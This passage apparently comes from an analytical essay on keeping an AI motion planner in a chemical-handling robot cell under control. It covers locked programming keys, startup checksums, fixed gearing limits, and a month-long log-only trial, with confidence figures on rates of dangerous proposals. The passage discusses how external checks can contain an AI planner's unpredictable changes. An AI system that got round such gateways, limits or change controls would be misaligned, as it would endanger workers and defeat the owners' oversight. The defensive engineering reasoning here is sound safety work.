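Supporters of the unrated design can reply that none of this is unique to AI. Factories have long installed new firmware, given contractors access to controllers and let inexperienced engineers write interlocks. They manage the risk with limits that software can't alter and a rule that nobody changes the safety system without an approved request. CISA similarly advises owners to integrate AI systems the same way as any new operational technology.

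This reply is convincing for access and for the gateway's rules, because neither changes unless someone changes it. The owner can keep the gateway's programming key in a locked cabinet. The gateway can also compute a checksum of its program and limits at every start, and keep the motors unpowered if the result differs from the approved value. An AI assistant could then draft a rule, but a person with the key would have to install it.

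Change control is less effective for the planner, because a hosted model can change without notice, and even an unchanged version may behave differently when the order notes or its record of refusals change. Conventional software often lets engineers test only the parts near a modification, but they can't do this with the planner.

Fixed hardware limits, such as gearing that holds the arm to 250 millimetres per second, avoid these difficulties for the hazards they cover. However, a movement planned at 800 millimetres per second then takes more than three times as long. The gearing also doesn't protect against mix-ups between acid and bleach, so for that hazard the owner still needs a rated sensor or evidence about each new planner.

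The owner can collect some of this evidence by running a new version alongside the old one for a month and sending its commands only to a log. That produces 43,200 proposals. If none is dangerous, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that the new version makes fewer than about one dangerous proposal in 14,000. The trial would reveal a version much worse than the old one, but it is far too short to show that the rate is at most one in 600,000, the highest the cell could tolerate if the gateway missed 1 per cent of dangerous proposals.
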